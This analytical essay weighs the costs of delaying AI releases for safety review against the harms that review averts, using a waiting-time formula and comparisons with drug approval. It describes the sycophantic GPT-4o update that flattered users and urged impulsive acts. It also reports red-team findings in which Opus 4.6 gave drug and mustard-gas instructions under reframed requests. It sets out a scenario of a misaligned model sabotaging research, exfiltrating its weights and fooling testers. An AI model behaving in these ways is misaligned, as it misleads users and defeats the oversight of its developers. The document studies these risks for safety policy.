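OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers who had talked to an updated model felt it was slightly off. The company had to choose between launching an update with good test results and holding it back because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

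The new version of GPT-4o was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and it had not explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

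OpenAI monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The update had been fully removed about five days after the first users received it.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback, but did not explain how the review had missed the problem. The second, published on 2 May, described the testers' doubts and the decision to launch anyway, and gave an early assessment of the cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes seem to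 have weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison, who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

Another month of the same tests would probably not have changed the result, because none of them measured sycophancy. A longer A/B test might even have made OpenAI more confident, since it would have collected more approval from users who enjoyed the flattery. It would have been more useful to spend a few days working out what felt off about the model and writing a test for it. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

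This was an update to an existing model, and OpenAI reserves some tests, such as those for severe risks, for potentially frontier models. The case is therefore limited evidence of how well a full review detects dangerous capabilities, but it shows that a clean result can be wrong when people have already noticed the problem but have no score to prove it.

### The case against more weeks

One counterargument is that evaluators find less in later weeks. They usually run their most informative tests first, and much of what follows confirms the early results. Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 offers some support. In each of two open-ended audits, Anthropic ran twenty automated investigators, pooled their findings, had a model suggest twenty new directions and repeated the process about fifty times, for a total of roughly 1,000 investigations per audit. None of the findings was broadly inconsistent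 with its earlier conclusions.

The audits added detail. Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions to make controlled drugs, but it occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. Corrections after the launch were even smaller. For example, a better method for detecting cheating lowered the model's score on one difficult exam from 53.1% to 53.0%.

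METR's extra checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fit the same pattern. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimated time horizon by 46 minutes, well within the margin of error. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, although METR did not have time for an exact comparison.

These examples mostly show that evaluators find less and less when they keep using similar methods, but a new kind of test can still find something important. In a small pilot, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 operate a computer with ordinary office programs, and an automated investigator got it to put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Some of the misuse in this pilot was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so it probably had the same weakness when Anthropic released it ten weeks earlier. An extra week spent building this pilot would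 have been more useful than an extra week of text conversations.

Another objection is that some faults appear only in use. Anthropic's main behavioural audit used about 100,000 queries, and the company says the audit is guaranteed to miss some very rare failures. If a fault occurs once in ten million queries, the audit would produce 0.01 cases on average, and an audit ten times as long would produce 0.1. A hypothetical service handling 100 million queries a day would produce an average of ten cases on its first day. For faults this rare, even months of testing are a poor substitute for monitoring after launch.

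Fixing a fault after release works if somebody notices it and the developer can undo the release. With the GPT-4o update, users could see the flattery, and OpenAI could switch them back to the older version. But people who get help with a weapon have no reason to complain, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded its weights. In its second account, OpenAI similarly says it relies on extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it knows about, and partly on real-world use to reveal subtler problems such as changes in tone.

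## What a week of waiting costs, and who pays

A safety review costs customers something only for as long as it delays the release.

### Customers, developers and rivals

A week's delay has three costs, which fall on different people. Customers go without the benefits of the new model. The developer loses revenue, and perhaps its position in the market. And some of the developer's business passes to rivals, which hurts the developer but benefits the rivals. For society as a whole,

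weekly cost = customers' loss + developer's lost profit − rivals' extra profit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week of delay costs customers $20 million and the developer $30 million, while its rivals earn $25 million more. Society then loses $25 million. Leaving out the rivals' gain would double the estimate to $50 million.

A sale that moves from one company to another is a loss to society only if the rival's model is worse or less safe. The customers' loss already includes any difference in quality, but a less safe model may also harm people who had no part in the sale, and that harm has to be added separately. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic has warned investors that other AI companies may not adopt similar safety measures. That worry is reasonable, but a developer in a hurry has an interest in believing that customers will switch because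 of the wait and that the model they switch to is less safe, and the worry counts against delay only if both are true.

### What the new model adds

Customers lose the difference in value between the new model and the best model they can already use. In another invented example, 20 million people would each gain $1 a week, after paying for the service, by switching to the new model. A delay would cost them $20 million a week, or $80 million over 4 weeks and $240 million over 12.

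If the new model is worth $10 a week to each user, a week of delay costs each user $1, because they still get $9 from the model they already have. Multiplying the number of users by $10 instead of $1 gives $200 million a week and $2.4 billion over 12 weeks, which is ten times too much.

The alternatives can also improve during the wait. Suppose a rival releases an equally good model at the same price seven weeks after the planned launch date, and all the customers switch to it immediately. A 12-week delay then costs them $140 million instead of $240 million, because their losses end after seven weeks. In practice, some would not switch, out of habit or because switching is a nuisance, and would lose for the full 12 weeks.

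A delay can also harm people who never use the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That is more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws. Fixing these flaws protects everyone who uses the software. But selected partners had been using the model to fix bugs before the public release, so delaying it would not have postponed all of this work.

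### Estimates of what AI is worth to users

The best-known attempt to value these benefits in dollars is by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis. They estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay. GDP mostly excludes this surplus for AI tools, since many people use them for free.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users of generative AI in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. The sum was one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, picked at random. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers,

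probability of accepting *p* dollars = Λ(α + β ln *p*),

where Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α and β are estimated from the survey. Half of users would accept the median price, exp(−α/β), which came to about $11 a month. The mean was much higher, at $124.50. To get the mean, the researchers added up the share of users who would refuse at each price from zero to $500. The national total is then

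$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year.

The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, reported in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. That year, four large AI companies took in roughly $7 billion from these products in the United States. The latest figure, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. It has risen since March because the number of users grew, even though the value per user fell slightly.

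These figures are rough. People may answer a survey differently than they would with real money at stake, and those who take online surveys may be keener on AI than other users. But 12% refused even $500, and the method counts nothing above that amount, so the mean may be too low. The large gap between mean and median suggests that a small group of heavy users gets most of the value. The estimates also leave out companies' profits and any harm or benefit to other people.

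The bigger problem for judging a release delay is that the survey asks about losing every AI tool. Dividing $172 billion by 52 gives $3.3 billion as the value of a week of AI to American consumers, but a delayed launch leaves them with all the tools they already have. The average respondent used 2.6 different products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user.

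In the surveys, the mean monthly value per user rose by $26.50 in the eight months to March 2026. Suppose that better models caused the whole rise, which overstates their effect because people also found new uses for the models they had. Seven weeks of progress across all AI tools would then be worth about $1.20 a week to the average user, or about 40 cents using the median. From March to July the value per user fell, although stronger models came out, so the same calculation gives a negative value. The invented $1 a week is therefore not obviously too low for an ordinary consumer, though it could be far too low for a programmer who uses a model all day.

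A better survey would ask about one model at a time. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, had participants talk to four AI assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. One assistant was then picked at random, and only participants who had bid at least what it cost to provide could buy it, at that cost. Since a bid could not change the price, participants did best by giving their true maximum. A developer could use the same method to compare its new model with the best one on the market. If people bid $3.00 for the new model and $2.20 for the other (invented figures), the new one is worth 80 cents a week more to them, before accounting for any difference in price. But one conversation with each model may be too short for people to notice improvements that matter in longer work.

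### Four weeks and twelve weeks

How much customers are missing also depends on how fast the alternatives improve. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from over 50 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, for OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

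Assuming that other releases keep their dates, a model that would have led for seven weeks still leads for three if it comes out four weeks late, but never leads if it comes out 12 weeks late. Only two of the 17 models, o1 and o1-mini, led for longer than 12 weeks.

The index can also measure how far the frontier moves in that time. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Its later fit, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

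| | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' loss at $1 a week each (invented) | $80 million | $240 million |
| The same, if a rival matches the model after seven weeks | $80 million | $140 million |
| What remains of a seven-week lead | 3 weeks | nothing |
| Rise in the best index score | 1.1 to 1.2 points | 3.2 to 3.5 points |

Twelve weeks of progress raises the index by about 3.2 points, the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Four weeks of progress is about a third of that, which is hard to detect for any one model because the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro spans nearly six points. But a point on the index has no fixed dollar value, and a model can improve a lot at one kind of work while its average rises only a little.

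The trend is also an average over many releases, and a few models are far above it. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, about six points above Epoch's trend line for that month. Users waiting for a model like that miss the whole jump, so they lose more from the same four-week delay than they would with a routine upgrade.

The seven-week figure understates how long a company holds the lead. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when it is well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Epoch's July analysis but slightly behind it in the September data. Many leading models also lost their place to a newer model from the same company. In the September data, OpenAI models led continuously from April to November 2025, about 31 weeks, and again from December 2025 to June 2026,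 about 26 weeks. OpenAI could have released some of these models a month late without losing the lead.

Customers waiting for a delayed closed model can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A developer that delays a leading model by four weeks is probably still ahead of the open-weight models, but a four-month delay might eliminate its lead.

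### The first Claude

Just before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back its first product for about six months. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in an interview (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*) that the company was unsure how safe such a new technology was, and unsure whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. By waiting, Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to have ChatGPT's success itself. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences" but also set the company's culture.

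He put no number on those consequences. He was also answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice. Before ChatGPT appeared, people had nothing comparable to use, so their loss from the delay was close to the model's whole value, as in the $10 calculation. Afterwards they had an alternative, so they lost less, and much of what Anthropic lost went to OpenAI.

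The case is a poor guide to what is lost by waiting for a routine review. Six months was a long wait even then, and it was partly due to fear of a race, which no test result could have settled. Today a six-month delay would last almost four times as long as the median lead on Epoch's index.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, a document that has to tell investors what could go wrong. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic said in a September draft that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It also called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it has to divide limited funds between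 safety, computing power and expensive staff.

The public version said more directly that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* adds that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of the last quarter's revenue.

These statements show what worries Anthropic, but they don't measure the cost of a delay. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. The 80% figure is also easy to misread, because if Anthropic had released those models a month later, many of the same customers would have paid for its older ones that month.

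The company's growth gives a better idea of what is at stake. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. According to thezvi, it had $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the second. Suppose that new models caused all of this growth and that every release had come out *d* weeks later. Revenue would then have been lower by a share of

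1 − 1.45^(−*d*/13),

because the quarter has 13 weeks. This comes to 2.8% for one week, 11% for four weeks and 29% for 12. On the third quarter's revenue, a four-week lag would have cost about $1.8 billion, or $140 million a week. The estimate is probably too high, since Anthropic would also have grown by adding server capacity and finding customers for existing models. It could be too low if customers who left for a rival stayed there.

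Most of that money would come out of profit. Customers pay for what they use, but Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers whether or not it needs them. It could recover some of the idle chips' value by using them for research or for the safety tests themselves.

Anthropic's third quarter also shows how falling behind can affect a developer. Its growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. thezvi attributes this partly to rivals having better models, but also to seasonal effects and customers' concerns about data retention with one model, so the effect of weaker models alone is unclear. He expects Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, to restore growth in the fourth quarter. If he is right, a developer can regain at least some of its position with its next good model.

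Developers who build on these models seem to switch quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that open models handled 13% of text traffic on the Vercel platform in April 2026 and more than half in August, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A company that delays a release can therefore lose traffic within months, but the customers who pay most may be slower to switch.

The developer therefore has a stronger reason to hurry than the public does. When a customer buys a rival's model instead, the developer loses the sale, but the public loses only any difference in usefulness or safety between the two models. An executive who says a month's delay would cost $1.8 billion may be right about the company's losses, but most of that sum does not belong in an estimate of the cost to everyone else.

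### The same delay on every release

Review delays do not add up across releases as long as work on the next model continues during each review. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 13 weeks, in weeks 0, 13, 26 and so on, and reviews each for four weeks. It releases them in weeks 4, 17, 30 and so on. The tenth model is four weeks late, like the first, rather than 40 weeks late.

Each model also spends the usual 13 weeks on the market before its successor arrives. In the example with 20 million users, customers lose $80 million per release, or $320 million a year with four releases. The yearly cost stays the same unless the number of users or the gain from each new model changes. On the index, at 15 points a year, a new model every 13 weeks adds about 3.8 points. Users go without that gain for 4 of every 13 weeks, so on average they are 1.2 points behind, the same as four weeks of progress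 in the table.

The "overlapping cadence" in Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern, since it implies that work on the next model begins before the last one is released. Although the lag stays the same length, a developer whose rivals don't wait will have a shorter lead with each model, and will never lead if its lead would have been less than four weeks.

If all developers waited the same four weeks, none would lose its place to another. Wang and Soni report that some analysts and experts think no leading company would slow down if that risked giving rivals an advantage. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. A shared delay would remove that obstacle, but it would still hurt customers, because the rival models they might have used instead would also be late.

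The lag does grow if reviews queue. Suppose one team can review only one model at a time, each review takes *T* weeks and a new model is ready every *R* weeks. If *T* is longer than *R*, the delay for the *n*th model is

*T* + (*n* − 1)(*T* − *R*).

If one team takes six weeks to review each model and a new model is ready every four weeks, the first model is six weeks late, the second eight and the tenth 24. The developer can keep the delay from growing by adding a second team or shortening the review of minor upgrades. According to CBS News, Anthropic's prospectus raises a similar concern that, as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, new models could come too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

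A review can also delay the next model by taking researchers or computing power away from it. If each review takes four weeks and adds one week to the next model's development, the first model is released four weeks late, the second five weeks late, and the tenth 13 weeks late. Delays could also build up this way if the developer's own researchers had to wait for the public release before using the new model in their work. But a developer can give its staff earlier access once a separate safety review allows it, so the final review need not delay their research.

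Lost sales could also slow the next model by leaving less money for chips. This seems unlikely to matter for Anthropic over a few weeks, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A smaller company that needs revenue from one model to pay for training the next can't wait as long.

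## Working out how many weeks of review are justified

Longer testing is more likely to find a serious fault, but each extra week usually raises that chance by less than the week before, while customers lose about the same amount from each week of delay. At some point, they lose more from another week of delay than the extra testing is worth. A short formula gives that point, although developers can only guess at some of its inputs.

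### The best length of a review

The formula has four inputs:

- *p*, the chance that the model has a serious fault that nobody has found yet
- *H*, the harm in dollars that finding the fault before release would avert
- *B*, what society loses for each week of delay, mostly benefits to customers
- *T*, the detection time, which measures how long testers need to find such a fault (earlier formulas used *T* for the length of testing)

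If the fault exists, testers find it within *t* weeks with probability 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*). That is 63% after *T* weeks, 86% after 2*T* and 95% after 3*T*. This assumes that testers who haven't found the fault yet have the same chance of finding it each week.

Suppose for now that every week of testing delays the release by a week. The expected net gain from *t* weeks is then

*V*(*t*) = *pH*(1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)) − *Bt*.

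After *t* weeks, further testing averts expected harm at a rate of (*pH*/*T*) exp(−*t*/*T*) a week, and costs *B* a week. The review should stop when the two are equal, so

best *t* = *T* ln(*pH*/(*TB*)).

If *pH*/*T* is below *B*, even the first day costs more than it is worth, and the best wait is zero.

In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance (*p*) of a fault that would cause $20 billion of harm (*H*), each week of delay loses $20 million (*B*), and the detection time (*T*) is two weeks. The expected harm *pH* is $200 million, and *pH*/(*TB*) is 200/(2 × 20) = 5. The best wait is 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2 weeks, which gives testers an 80% chance of finding the fault if there is one. The review averts $160 million of expected harm and costs $64 million, for a net gain of about $96 million.

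The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | *pH*/(*TB*) | Best wait | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.2 weeks | 80% |
| *T* = 1 week | 10 | 2.3 weeks | 90% |
| *B* = $200 million | 0.5 | zero | – |
| *H* = $2 billion | 0.5 | zero | – |
| *p* = 10% | 50 | 7.8 weeks | 98% |
| *p* = 0.1% | 0.5 | zero | – |

Halving the detection time shortens the best wait by almost a week, yet testing still finds more faults, and the net gain rises from $96 million to $134 million. Faster testing can also lengthen the best wait. If *T* falls from eight weeks to five, the best wait rises from 1.8 weeks to 3.5, because testing that was barely worth waiting for has become useful.

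Tests can still be worth running when the best wait is zero, because testers can work while engineers prepare the launch. If that preparation takes another two weeks and *T* is two weeks, testers have a 63% chance of finding the fault without delaying the release. In the original example, testing would still last 3.2 weeks, but two weeks of it would overlap with launch preparation, so the release would be delayed by only 1.2 weeks.

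Analysis and sign-off also add to the delay, without finding anything new. In the original example, if they took more than 4.8 weeks, that extra delay would cost more than the $96 million gain.

### Working backwards from a proposed wait

Someone who has to judge a proposed review can turn the formula around. A wait of *t* weeks is the best choice only if

*pH* = *TB* exp(*t*/*T*).

With *B* at $20 million and *T* at two weeks, a four-week wait implies expected harm of about $300 million, such as a 1% chance of $30 billion. A 12-week wait implies about $16 billion, such as a 1% chance of $1.6 trillion. The second figure is so high because, with a two-week detection time, testers would find 95% of the faults within six weeks. If testers find the fault more slowly, with a *T* of six weeks, the same 12-week wait implies expected harm of less than $900 million.

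Anyone who proposes a review of several months should therefore say either that the possible harm is enormous or that the tests are slow. If the reason is slow tests, they should first ask whether more staff or computing power would speed up the tests.

### False alarms, repairs and guesswork

The formula ignores false alarms. Suppose 10% of sound models trigger one, and staff need three weeks to resolve it. The delay costs an average of 0.1 × 3 × $20 million = $6 million per review, a small part of the $96 million gain. False alarms change the best review length only if longer testing causes more of them. If each extra week raises the chance of a false alarm by three percentage points, the cost of testing rises by $1.8 million a week and the best review length falls by about a day.

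Repairs also take time. If the developer needs six weeks to fix a real fault, customers lose another $120 million, which is less than 1% of the $20 billion in the example. But if the fault would do only $200 million of harm, the same delay would cancel most of the benefit of finding it, and releasing the model with a warning might be better.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows *p* or *H* well. In the table, making *p* ten times larger raises the best wait from 3.2 weeks to almost eight, and making it ten times smaller reduces the wait to zero. Smaller errors change the answer less because the formula uses a logarithm, so doubling *p* or *H* adds 1.4 weeks to the best wait.

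When *H* is uncertain, reviewers should use its average rather than its most likely value. Suppose a fault would probably cause $2 billion of harm but has a 10% chance of causing $182 billion. The average is $20 billion, which justifies 3.2 weeks of review, while the most likely value of $2 billion justifies none. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is probably about the small chance of a very bad outcome, for which there is the least evidence.

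The formula also assumes that testers will find any fault eventually. As the Opus 4.6 tests showed, some faults stay hidden however long testers repeat the same methods. If the tests can detect only 60% of serious faults, the best wait in the example falls to 2.2 weeks, and testers have only a 40% chance of finding the fault. Poor tests therefore justify a shorter wait, unless the developer can use the time to build better ones.

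### Why most worthwhile reviews find nothing

If a model has a 1% chance of a serious fault and a review has an 80% chance of finding it, 99.2% of reviews will find no such fault. Among 1,000 models reviewed, ten would have a serious fault and testers would find eight of these, averting $160 billion of harm. The waiting would cost $64 billion in total. The reviews are well worth it overall, although 992 of them would delay a release by 3.2 weeks without finding a serious fault.

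A developer with four releases a year would need about 31 years on average to find its first serious fault this way. Staff can't tell beforehand which model has the fault, so they have to judge the wait by what they knew when they decided on it, even though someone in the company would probably call the reviews a waste long before one found a serious fault.

A clean result is also useful because it lowers the chance that the model has a serious fault, in the example from 1% to 0.2%. At that point further testing would avert about 0.2% × $20 billion / 2 = $20 million of expected harm a week. This equals the cost of waiting, so the review should stop there.

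However, a clean result doesn't show that the wait was justified either, since a model with no possible faults would also pass. A long series of clean results can at least rule out high values of *p*. If one model in ten had a serious fault, the chance of 50 clean reviews in a row would be only 1.5%. The chance would be 67% if one in 100 had a fault, and 96% if one in 1,000 did. A developer therefore can't tell from its track record whether *p* is closer to 1% or 0.1%, although the best wait is 3.2 weeks in the first case and zero in the second.

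### Harm that a withdrawal can undo

How much harm a review averts depends partly on how quickly the developer could stop the harm after release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault causes $400 million of harm a week. The total is $20 billion if the harm takes 50 weeks to end, but $2 billion if the developer notices the fault and withdraws the model after five weeks. The first total justifies a wait of 3.2 weeks, while the second is too small to justify any wait.

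This is a good argument for releasing a closed model quickly if users will notice the fault and withdrawing the model will end the harm, as with the GPT-4o update. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps someone make a weapon, because the attacker keeps the instructions after the developer switches the model off.

Developers can't rely on withdrawing or correcting a model after release if its weights are open. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its planned open-weight model for the second time in about a month and gave no new date. Silicon UK quotes Sam Altman as saying the company needed more safety tests and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Safety may not have been the only reason, since the vice president who led the project said OpenAI wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis". But Altman's argument holds regardless of the company's motives. Users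 can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't force them to install a corrected version.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that withdrawing a closed model from a public service stops outsiders from misusing it there, but thieves could still steal the weights. The weights exist as soon as the developer has trained the model, so delaying the release doesn't prevent theft either. Better security would reduce this risk more than another week of tests would.

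### Withheld benefits and less careful rivals

The main argument against waiting is that people go without a good model's benefits during the delay. If *B* is high enough, even a serious risk may not justify a delay. In the example, the best wait falls to zero when a week of delay costs $100 million.

Having more users doesn't necessarily justify a shorter review. With ten times as many users, the weekly loss from waiting is about ten times as large, but a fault that hurts a fixed share of users also does ten times the harm, so the best wait stays the same. A higher *B* shortens the wait when each user gains more from the model, or when most of the harm doesn't depend on the number of users.

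Less careful rivals can make waiting more harmful. Suppose some customers respond to a delay by switching to a less safe model, which adds $30 million of expected harm a week. *B* then rises from $20 million to $50 million, and the best wait falls from 3.2 weeks to 1.4. The extra harm counts only if customers do switch and the other model is less safe.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post from AI Futures Notes, makes a broader case against waiting. A public release shows people what AI can do, which helps society respond in time. It also gives outside safety researchers better models to study, equips more of the people who defend against attacks, and keeps any one company from having the most powerful systems to itself. The blogger thinks that releasing a model only to selected partners loses most of these benefits.

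These benefits are hard to quantify, but they belong in *B*. Some harms of release are just as hard to quantify. The blogger concedes that if a model is among the first with a real risk of catastrophic misuse, delaying it probably lowers the risk in the short term. Rivals can also use a public model to speed up their own AI research, which the blogger considers perhaps the biggest drawback of release. The blogger opposes most delays but is "far from confident" in that view.

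One of its main examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then used internally for four months without releasing it to the public. A three-week review after a clean result withholds a model for much less time, so the argument is stronger against open-ended holds than against short reviews, unless the developer has been using the model internally for months before the review begins.

### Danger before release

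Marius Hobbhahn worries that a misaligned model could do harm before its release, which is also an objection to delaying releases. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Axios. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened while OpenAI was testing the models for safety, so a later release would not have prevented it.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a longer treatment of internal use, Stix, Pistillo, Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else gets them. According to METR, during that time thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model itself could sabotage research or copy its weights to computers outside the company's control.

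In the formula, *H* includes only the harm that a company would avert by finding the fault before release. If half of the $20 billion would happen during training and internal use, *H* falls to $10 billion and the best wait falls from 3.2 weeks to 1.8. If all of it would happen before release, the delay achieves nothing. But some harm does depend on release, because a criminal without access to the company's systems can't use its model for cyberattacks until the company releases it or someone steals it. METR accepts this, and considers testing before release probably necessary but insufficient.

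Hobbhahn's objection is therefore mostly a reason to test earlier. If testers find a fault before employees start using the model widely, they prevent harm from internal use as well as harm after release. Earlier testing also means that researchers, rather than customers, wait for the model. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, along with better security and monitoring.

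A long delay could even make matters worse if the developer keeps using the model internally. The post on AI Futures Notes describes how a misaligned model could help build its successor and pass on its goals while the public knows nothing about either model. By the time the successor was ready for release, it might be able to fool the testers or escape. The blogger would therefore delay a public release only if the developer also slowed development and internal use. If a model can almost automate AI research, the post suggests releasing it to the public before using it for that research.

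This scenario depends on systems more capable than those most reviews cover today, and nobody can yet quantify it. But it exposes a weakness in the formula, which treats the weeks before release as safe. A developer can reduce the problem by testing a model before internal use begins and releasing it soon afterwards, which would give both METR and the blogger much of what they want.

### The comparison with drug approval

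Economists have argued about a similar trade-off in medicine for more than 50 years. In 1962 a US law began to require proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also removed a 180-day limit on how long the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take to reject an application.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new chemical drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. His model, fitted to the earlier years using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors, predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 drug law. He concluded that patients lost far more from useful drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

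That result is mostly about drugs that companies never introduced, whereas an AI review that finds no problems only postpones a release. Peltzman also left the effects on safety to a longer study, which does deal with delay. According to Reason's *Drug Regulations*, an admiring summary from 1973, he estimated that the law added at least two years to the development of a drug. He put the cost of a two-year delay to a major advance, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, at about $1 billion, and the savings from preventing a typical drug disaster at $100 million. He considered such a delay at least as likely as a prevented disaster. On those estimates, the extra two years cost at least ten times what they save.

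These figures are rough because Peltzman's model used only 15 years of data, and major advances and disasters are so rare that a few cases decide the result. He did check the decline against British figures. The United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug approval. Under the Act, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepts deadlines for its decisions, now six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, proposed a method for weighing the gain in speed against the loss in safety. Philipson and Sun put the total value of faster review to patients and companies at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the total cost of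 any loss of safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

The study's lowest estimate of the gain is only $1.4 billion above its highest estimate of the loss. A single drug can account for a large part of the harm. Merck withdrew the widely used painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. If official reports missed many of the injuries from one such drug, the loss could exceed the gain.

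How regulators save time also matters. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those last days later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The researchers suspect that the deadlines cut short the final discussions of risks and warning labels, but they say faster decisions may still do more good than harm.

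In an earlier article quoted in Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and other colleagues argued that hiring more staff would make review as efficient as deadlines do, without the added risk. In the formula, more staff shortens *T*, so reviewers find more faults in the same time, while a deadline only cuts *t*. AI developers that fix a launch date before testing ends may have the same problem as the FDA, since reviewers then have to settle the hardest questions in the last few days.

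Reviewers also have to decide how much evidence is enough. They can err by approving a bad drug or by rejecting a good one. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses data on how much harm each disease does to look for the rule that minimises the total expected harm from both errors.

In the working paper behind that article, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) compared their results with the usual standard, which accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that the best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than the usual standard. They also worked backwards from a given standard to the harms it implies, as one can from a 12-week review.

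For the same reason, one fixed waiting period is unlikely to suit every AI model. A closed model that can be withdrawn within hours may need less evidence than an open-weight model with similar abilities. A developer that applies the same standard to both is probably too strict with one or too lenient with the other.

### Where the comparison fails

Drug trials are better evidence than most AI tests because a pill works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, although patients outside the trial may be older or sicker. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* argues that an AI's behaviour during development and testing does not reliably predict its behaviour after release. Running an AI test more times may therefore only repeat the same misleading result, whereas adding patients to a drug trial makes its estimate more precise.

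AI models also often differ from drugs in who bears the risk. A drug mostly endangers the patients who take it, and they can weigh that danger against their illness. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer, for example, may reasonably accept a risky drug. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model and may get nothing in return for the risk.

Delaying a drug also usually does more harm than delaying a model. Patients may have no other treatment, and some die during the delay. *Peltzman Revisited* found unprecedented net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020, when people had no older vaccine. Most AI users can keep using an existing model during a delay. The delays also differ in length. A two-year delay is normal in the drug studies. The median AI model leads Epoch's index for seven weeks, so at that rate about 15 models would lead it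 over two years.

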